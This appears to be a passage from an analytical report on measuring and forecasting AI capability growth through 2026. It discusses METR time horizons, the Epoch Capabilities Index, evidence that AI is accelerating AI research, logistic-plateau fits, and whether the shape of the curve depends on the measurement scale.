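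By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they have "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It estimates how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup. This avoids these problems with horizons but requires a reliable measure of uplift, which is hard to get.

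### Why exponential inputs can give a straight line

The ECI can rise in a straight line while the inputs behind it multiply. Suppose that capability *C* goes up by a fixed number of points, *k*, each time effective compute rises tenfold. Effective compute, *E*, is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods:

C = C₀ + k log₁₀ E

If *E* grows by a factor of *g* every year, log₁₀ *E* increases by log₁₀ *g* and capability rises by *k* log₁₀ *g* points each year. Exponential growth in *E* therefore produces linear growth in capability. If *E* grew by the same amount each year, capability would rise more and more slowly.

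Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Training compute has also grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, has grown roughly 30-fold a year, or 1.48 orders of magnitude. At 15 points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 10 points. Three years of progress, or 45 points, corresponds to 125 times as much physical compute and 27,000 times as much effective compute. These figures are rough because the sixfold estimate covers the whole period, not only the years after 2024.

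A modest-looking bend in the index can reflect a very large change in its inputs. Doubling the slope, with *k* unchanged, would take 900-fold growth a year instead of 30-fold. If physical computing kept growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 180-fold a year instead of sixfold.

A point on the index may not be worth the same at every level. The index has grown linearly while the time horizon has grown exponentially, and the two findings are compatible. Exponential growth in inputs doesn't imply that progress is about to stop. In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth in computing, power and data to 2030 and judged that developers can probably overcome the bottlenecks.

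### Computing, algorithms and reinforcement learning

More training compute is a poor explanation for the change in 2024. Compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, and by the equation above, steady growth should give a steady slope. An unusually large increase in compute for one training run could explain a single model above the trend. A lasting change in slope requires faster gains in efficiency, or a new method that gets more capability from each unit of compute.

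Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since developers began using it more heavily around the time of the change. Within the same few months, models also began to write out long chains of reasoning and companies used more computing power for each answer, and Epoch's comparison cannot separate the effects of the three.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer. He relied largely on charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much computing per answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

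Developers could afford this at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 2, and the next one to 11. The third step therefore multiplies the total cost by 5.5, while the first raises it by only about 9% for the same gain in capability. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forecast, likewise predicts that growth in horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

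The slowdown had not shown up in Anthropic's results by October 2026. Ord's slopes come from a handful of charts from one company and describe what happens when a developer does more of the same training, so they don't rule out better training methods. Ord's point about cost is stronger. If a model scores higher because it writes 30 times as much before it answers, users pay for the extra text every time, and part of the measured speed-up comes from people being willing to spend more.

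### AI in AI research

AI may now also be speeding up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output under all the standard economic models he tried. His argument assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

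Estimates had been lower a few months earlier. Todd was writing soon after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6 but seemed to represent six months of progress at the company's usual rate. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. Because research also needs computing for experiments, Todd reckoned that a 1.6-fold gain in labour would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which was too little to explain Mythos. Todd thought it likelier that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic had increased training compute unusually sharply. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the model before it, which suggests that it was much bigger.

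METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far better evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

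Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

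Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. The 1.9 figure is public, but outsiders have to trust METR for the 80% figure, which matters more for identifying the cause. METR also said that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

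### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The growth rates above are enough to follow the reasoning:

1. Fivefold growth in computing is 0.70 factors of ten a year and sixfold growth in efficiency is 0.78, for a total of 1.48.
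2. Doubling the total gives 2.95. Computing still supplies only 0.70, so efficiency has to supply 2.26, which is 2.9 times its old rate.
3. Progress in efficiency needs both researchers and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, it is proportional to the square root of their product. If only labour speeds up, it must do so by 2.9² = 8.4 times.

Cotra estimates that labour must speed up 4 to 9 times for progress to double. The speed-up needed to keep that pace then rises, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is a tenfold speed-up in labour, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

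The agreement between the last two figures is encouraging. But earlier in the year good judges put the speed-up at a factor of 1.6, and anyone who therefore finds a factor of ten hard to believe has a reason to doubt either the doubling or AI's share in it. Self-reports can't resolve this, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing have equal weight.

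### Other readings of the chart

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from that error.

Mythos could account for some of the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with no change in speed before or after it. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule this out, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones. They are probably earlier or later versions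 of those public models, so they would add less independent evidence than two separate models.

dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research changes this to 1.69. A jump plus a smaller speed-up is less dramatic than a doubling, but it is still a speed-up. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. The same post lists duller possibilities. The error bars are wide enough for noise to explain a good deal, and Anthropic has been hiring: two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes named that as a main factor.

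Noise will be less of a problem as more data comes in. In simulations with a single clean break, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a twofold speed-up in the index within two to three months. A speed-up is harder to detect in data from a dozen models by one company, with a possible jump in the middle.

### From faster progress to a feedback loop

Faster progress now does not mean progress will keep getting faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. With a fixed supply of computing power, the loop can accelerate only if all three stages are strong.

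Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in the index went with a large rise in useful labour. In the second stage, a doubling without faster growth in computing is evidence against some economists' view that a shortage of computing would cancel out almost any gain in labour. The shortage could still limit progress later, though. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers can't find them until they have big enough computers. The third stage looks only a little stronger than before. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but thinks the runaway version "could go either way".

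The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws much stronger conclusions from METR's figures. If progress has become 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The update places this five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. That scenario's time-horizon curve ran too high in 2025, but by this measure the scenario was too slow a year later. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. All the group's forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

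Others have interpreted the same year's developments differently. In a conversation published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

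## Could the same data be the start of a plateau?

Epoch AI compared eight curves, none of which has a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted logistic curves, which do have a ceiling, to METR's time horizons. In the abstract, they deny that the data support exponential growth, but in the main text they call continued exponential growth plausible and argue only that a plateau has similar support. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

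### A logistic fit

Ge and colleagues used METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here *h* is a model's 50% horizon, *d* is its release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The two *δ* values set how steeply and when the curve climbs. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. On this fit, the horizon was already more than halfway to its ceiling. METR had also considered a logistic curve in its original paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

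### Base ability times reasoning ability

A curve on its own gives no reason why progress should level off, so Ge and colleagues proposed one. Base models, they argue, improved exponentially while developers could afford to keep adding data and parameters, and then slowed when this became too expensive. Reasoning models then started a second wave. The researchers multiply the two abilities together, because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model:

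horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and reasoning is zero for a model that answers straight away. If *γ₂* were 5, fully developed reasoning would turn a 20-minute horizon into a two-hour one. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which *k* equally steep logistic curves have inflection points a distance *α* apart (at least 2):

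f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Each curve is almost exponential well before its inflection point and close to 1 well after it, when it no longer adds to growth. With three curves, the product grows by a factor of about e³, or 20, per unit of time at first. That factor falls to about 7.4 after the first curve flattens and 2.7 after the second, and growth stops only when the third flattens. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow by at most a factor of four.

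The theorem explains how growth can outlast any single technology, but it doesn't match METR's record. The logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downward, as does a sum of such logarithms, so the doubling time of the product can only get longer, whereas METR's has become shorter. The equation that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because the "1 +" in the bracket keeps the reasoning factor at 1 until reasoning models exist. The factor then starts to rise, so a new method can speed growth up.

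### Why the fit favours a plateau

Ge and colleagues scored each curve by its mean squared error on the horizons. The last column below shows the square root of that score, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two-part, logistic | Passes and failures | 203.69 | 14 |
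| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two-part, spline (a flexible curve) | Passes and failures | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two-part, exponential | Passes and failures | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The researchers warn that this comparison is neither rigorous nor fair. The curves were fitted to minimise different errors, the two-part model has more parameters than METR's line, and every score comes from the same data as the fit. In the bottom row, *γ₂* is near zero, which reduces the two-part exponential to an ordinary one like METR's. If both had been fitted to minimise squared error, it would score at least as well as METR's, but its squared error is more than eight times as large. Much of the table therefore reflects how the researchers fitted each curve rather than whether the curve has a ceiling.

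The single logistic curve has the lowest error partly because it is the only one fitted to minimise squared error in minutes. That method gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and a curve that put it at 20 seconds would be wrong by a factor of ten but add only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10% would add about 300. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, so the tenfold error counts almost 600 times as much as the 10% error.

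The logistic fit depends on five models from 2025. On METR's original suite, the record time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 94 for o3, 109 for Grok 4, 138 for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That is roughly 13 minutes a month, and steady gains look like the middle of an S-curve. But the same rise, over 268 days, also means the horizon doubled every 165 days, faster than METR's long-run trend of 207 days. The error bars on each horizon are often a factor of two in both directions, so the data are consistent with either description.

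The two-part model was fitted to passes and failures, so it doesn't have this weighting problem, but it has too little data. At most seven of the 15 models could reason at length, and the newest of those seven came out more than six months before the estimated inflection point for reasoning.

### The models that passed the ceiling

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. In early June 2025 the record time horizon was between o3's 94 minutes and Grok 4's 109, so an inflection point then would imply a ceiling of 3.1 to 3.6 hours. With METR's revised figure of 121 minutes for o3, the ceiling would be about four hours.

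On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, METR published a time horizon above the ceiling, an estimate of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's list of models doesn't include Opus 4.5. On its own, the estimate was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its confidence interval started at 110 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence against the ceiling. METR added it on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, with a corrected 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an interval starting at 5.3 hours. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the success curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would still leave Opus 4.6 at almost eight hours. An error in the human task times that affected all tasks equally would not bring Opus 4.6 under the ceiling either, because it would change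 the 2025 horizons, and the ceiling calculated from them, by the same factor as Opus 4.6's horizon.

The two-part model is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and only then levels off. If the time horizon doubles every 207 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it reaches 3.7 hours in early February 2026 and 5.6 hours in early June. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was far above both curves, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

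In the two-part model, base ability and reasoning would each be at least halfway to their ceilings by June 2026, so neither could double again. The horizon, which is their product, would therefore stay below four times its June level, or about 22 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, above that limit, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

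The new task suite could explain the excess. January's revision raised GPT-5's result by 55%, and a similar rise would turn about 17 hours into 27. The growth rate is a better test, because a plateau that began in July should have lengthened the doubling time. However, the doubling time is averaged over many months, so it might not show a slowdown that began in late summer.

METR also found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This finding doesn't depend on time horizons, so it is separate evidence against a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

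### Did base ability level off?

The two-part model also implies that base ability was already more than halfway to its ceiling by the end of 2024. One way to check this is to test models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. For these models, reasoning is zero in the equation, so the horizon depends only on base ability and should never reach twice its November 2024 level.

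Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon has doubled roughly every year. At that rate it would have quadrupled by November 2026. A September 2026 follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

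The Astra estimate is very uncertain. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit a curve well. So the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate on short-answer tests from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The raw scores are more reliable. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and it scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles, up from 1%. Most of these tests are short questions and puzzles, not software projects like METR's, but the scores don't suggest that base ability is close to a ceiling.

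Pre-training loss is another way to assess base models. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and publishes a curve showing the loss of Anthropic's models falling over time.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released similar data for 13 of its models, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

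The sudden change may have an ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, then said that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together the results of two years of research. If this is right, Ge and colleagues were correct that base progress had slowed, at least at OpenAI, but mistook a problem the company could fix for a ceiling. However, the loss data don't show a turn in late 2024. The same slow decline fits the whole period from 2022, including the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

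### The forecast of a slowdown in reinforcement learning

A forecast posted on LessWrong in early 2026 predicted a slowdown for a different reason, which was that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of computing. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The author's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and that time horizons would be back to doubling every seven months in 2027, though the author thought progress might speed up instead.

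The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported tenfold growth a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The forecast for 2027 cannot be tested yet.

Its reasoning about reinforcement learning could also be right even though growth continued, because the recovery in pre-training gave developers another source of progress. Companies may also have adopted reinforcement learning at different times. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

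If the data show the start of a plateau, Anthropic's progress should slow once the easy gains are gone. METR guesses that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, which implies no such slowdown. Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence, so results from 2027 may be a better test than anything now public.

### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate early

A logistic curve can be written in terms of the exponential curve *E* that it resembles at first and its ceiling *K*:

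h = E / (1 + E/K)

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by the fraction *h/K*, which is 5% at a twentieth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. METR's estimate for a single model is typically uncertain by a factor of two, and the shortfall reaches that size only at the inflection point. Data from many models can reveal a bend sooner, but only if the growth rate would otherwise have stayed constant, and the growth rate in METR's data has already changed.

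The table below assumes an exponential curve that passes through 60 minutes in March 2025 and doubles every seven months.

| Ceiling | Horizon in March 2025 | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | May 2026 |
| 40 hours | 59 minutes | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 60 minutes | Mid-2031 |

The highest of the three ceilings is 500 times the lowest, but the March 2025 horizons differ by only 12 minutes. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, was 28 to 94 minutes, which includes all three horizons. METR did not fit a logistic curve partly because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

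A wrong estimate of the ceiling affects the predicted date of a plateau less than its predicted height. Doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by one doubling time, so a thousandfold error moves the date by about ten doubling times. That is almost six years if horizons double every seven months but only three years if they double every 3.6 months, so faster growth would reach any fixed ceiling sooner.

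This uncertainty also weakens the case for exponential growth. If the ceiling were 100 hours, a 27-hour horizon would be only 27% below the exponential curve, and METR could easily miss a gap of that size. The trend on METR's chart could therefore look straight even if a plateau were only a few doublings away.

The tasks themselves can also cause a bend in the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. The leading models moved through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid rise in the length of tasks they could complete required little extra ability. A slowdown after that would have made the data look like an S-curve, even if ability had improved at a constant rate.

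### Growth that depends on new methods

The failed forecasts don't refute the idea behind the two-part model, because a product of logistic curves can keep growing as long as new curves are added. The recent record fits that description fairly well, with larger training runs followed by reasoning and then by a recovery in pre-training. Ge and colleagues argue that extending METR's line assumes that breakthroughs will continue, and that the horizon data can't show whether they will. This point is sound and doesn't depend on their dates for the inflection points.

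The idea is also hard to disprove, because a forecaster can always add another component if growth continues. It can be tested only if someone names the components in advance and predicts when they will decline, as Ge and colleagues did.

Measuring the components separately would give earlier warning of a plateau than measuring the combined trend. If pre-training loss stopped falling while time horizons kept rising, progress would depend more on reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Something like this happened in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pre-training loss was falling slowly but time horizons were doubling about every three months.

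## Does the shape of the curve depend on the scale chosen?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line, with one bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons for the same models, measured in minutes, have risen exponentially. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on two scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself. If he is right, nobody can yet say whether capability in general is growing exponentially, however good the data.

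### What "exponential" requires of a scale

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal differences in what is being measured. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or minutes, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another.

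The invented scores below belong to four models that came out a year apart. The last two columns rewrite the same scores.

| Year | Score | Score + 100 | log₂(score / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 140 | 2 |
| 3 | 80 | 180 | 3 |

All three versions rank the models in the same order, so ordinal data give no reason to prefer one, even though growth is exponential in the first and linear in the last. An interval scale permits adding 100 to every score but not taking logarithms. The yearly gain doubles with or without the extra 100, so it is meaningful to say that progress is accelerating. But the yearly growth factor, which is always 2 for the original scores, rises from 1.09 to 1.29 after the addition, so a claim that capability grows by a constant factor is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

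The share of questions a model gets right is a ratio scale for correct answers, but not for the ability behind them. As Lewis points out, a pupil who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but not 50% better. Similarly, running speed is on a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to it.

Games come closest to an exception. Chess ratings derive from a model in which doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. That is a ratio scale for winning, and being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. Most work, however, has no opponent. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it would be strange to call it 1,000 times better at programming.

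### The link between test scores, the index and horizons

Epoch AI treats its index as an interval scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the size of these steps comes from the S-shaped curve in the index's formula, not from the data. With that curve, improving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and improving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores equally well. On that line, the second improvement is only 1.65 times the first.

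Lewis accepts that this choice hardly changes the broad shape of the index. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* expects that steady progress is more likely to look like a straight line on the index than on a chart of log horizons, because the index draws on more varied tests. That variety is a good reason to trust the index's ranking of models, but it doesn't establish how much capability a point represents.

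METR's horizons are also close to a simple function of test scores. Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed against its release date, and the result looks much like METR's chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis. The horizon roughly doubles with every six percentage points of score, so a model that completes 62% of the tasks has about four times the horizon of one that completes 50%. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had already suggested that horizons might add little information beyond accuracy.

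The range of METR's suite explains the six points. Its tasks take people between one second and about 30 hours, a factor of 108,000, or 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain 6% of them, so a model whose horizon doubled would complete about another 6% of the suite. This relationship is empirical, because it depends on models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship of that kind on video-understanding tasks. A higher score on those tasks would therefore be weak evidence of a longer horizon.

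The index fits the same pattern. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* also forecasts horizons by treating their logarithm as a linear function of the index. At five points per doubling, the index's growth would imply that horizons doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months since then. These figures are close to METR's doubling times for its long-run trend and for recent models, respectively. Someone who calls progress steady because of the index and someone who calls it explosive because of the horizons are largely describing the same results.

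### One version against all earlier progress

Lewis tests the idea that minutes measure capability by taking it literally. On METR's figures after its March 2026 correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would be almost one and a half times as large as all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

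On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes is 13.1 doublings, so the step is a tenth of the progress since 2019, which most people would find much easier to believe.

Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon was very uncertain. Lewis calculates that on 80% horizons, the step to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But any exponential has large recent gains compared with its past. If a quantity doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more than all the time before them. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On an early version of Epoch's index, it was about twice as large. Many people felt that the step to GPT-5 was the smaller of the two.

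Only a change in the shape of the scale, such as taking logarithms, removes the odd result. The usual cautions about horizons don't remove it. If real work is messier than METR's tasks and every horizon should be half as long, the step to Opus 4.6 shrinks by half, but so does all the earlier progress.

### Why human time may rise exponentially

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the people whose times METR uses:

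human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

On this view, each step in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, and a less able person needs a constant multiple of an abler person's time. Suppose each level of difficulty doubles the time, and a model masters two more levels every year. Its horizon might go from 1 minute to 4, 16 and then 64 minutes, growing exponentially although the model gains the same two levels each year.

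Research on human testing gives this some support. Response times tend to spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, from simple reactions to untimed online tests, and differences in ability act roughly as multipliers. METR's data look similar. Its contractors took many times as long as the maintainers of the same code, and METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. On Lewis's view, that "true length" depends on which professionals do the task, because a task that takes one group two hours would take another group one hour or four.

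This evidence shows that people differ by multiples. It is weaker evidence that levels of difficulty are equally spaced, because statistical models of response time often already place difficulty on a logarithmic scale. Lewis allows that the numbers would also fit if time were the proper measure of ability and people's impressions of ability were roughly logarithmic, as hearing and sight are. The argument shows that exponential growth in time horizons doesn't prove exponential growth in capability, but it doesn't establish that capability grows linearly.

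### Could the tests have produced the 2024 speed-up?

A change of scale can turn a smooth exponential into a straight line, but it can't so easily remove a sudden bend. Let *y(t)* be capability on one scale and *f(y)* the same capability on another. The slope on the new scale is:

f′(y) · y′(t)

If the speed of progress suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles on every other scale that is smooth at that point. This is because *y* has the same value immediately before and after the bend, so *f′(y)* does too, and it cancels out of the ratio of the two slopes. The bends that Epoch AI found in 2024 can therefore come from the choice of scale only if the scales themselves bend at that level of capability. Lewis proposes that they do, because both scales join easier tests to harder ones.

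METR's suite combines SWAA, whose tasks take people up to 30 seconds, with HCAST, whose tasks take a minute or more. An HCAST task resembles a chain of short steps that all have to go right. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task with 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. A model that improved at a constant speed could therefore appear to speed up once it had mastered SWAA and begun to make progress on HCAST. Lewis finds that scores do begin to rise faster at about 25%, close to the point where SWAA ends.

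For the index, Lewis points to a wave of new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so the same gain in ability raises scores more. The index's formula allows for differences in slope, so steeper benchmarks alone wouldn't bend the trend, but a change in what the index measures could. If the newer tests depend more on reasoning, reasoning models would seem to pull ahead partly because the index now gives more weight to what they do well. WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so this explanation would predict no acceleration on it, and it is the one measure on which Epoch AI found none.

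Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. Lewis also didn't refit the index on separate sets of benchmarks, expecting the smaller samples to be too noisy. If valuable work needs more reasoning as it gets harder, tests that lean towards reasoning may track capability rather than distort the measure of it.

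METR's checks give the explanation mixed support. All the tasks that METR added in January 2026 came from HCAST, and the measured growth since 2023 became faster, so the mix of tasks matters. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Lewis attributes this to the join between the suites, because a single curve is fitted to short tasks with a shallow slope and longer tasks with a steep one, and it can become steeper once the model passes all the short tasks. But METR saw a substantial fall only for Opus 4.6, so this effect can't explain a bend among the models of 2024.

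Two other facts make it less likely that a join in METR's suite caused the acceleration. METR found that dropping SWAA changes the horizons by less than 10%, whereas the horizon grew 91-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The dates also don't match well. Epoch AI detected the acceleration in data from 2023 onwards, and GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was already 3.5 minutes, seven times the length of the longest SWAA task. The leading models had mostly progressed beyond SWAA's tasks well before the bend that Epoch AI dates to October 2024. Lewis's explanation is more plausible for the index, where the new benchmarks arrived at about the right time.

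### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, *f*:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here *α* is a system's ability, *β* is a slope that all the systems share, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The function *f* can take whatever shape best fits the data, as long as it never falls as tasks get longer. In METR's version, *f* is a straight line. A second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and related tasks resemble each other.

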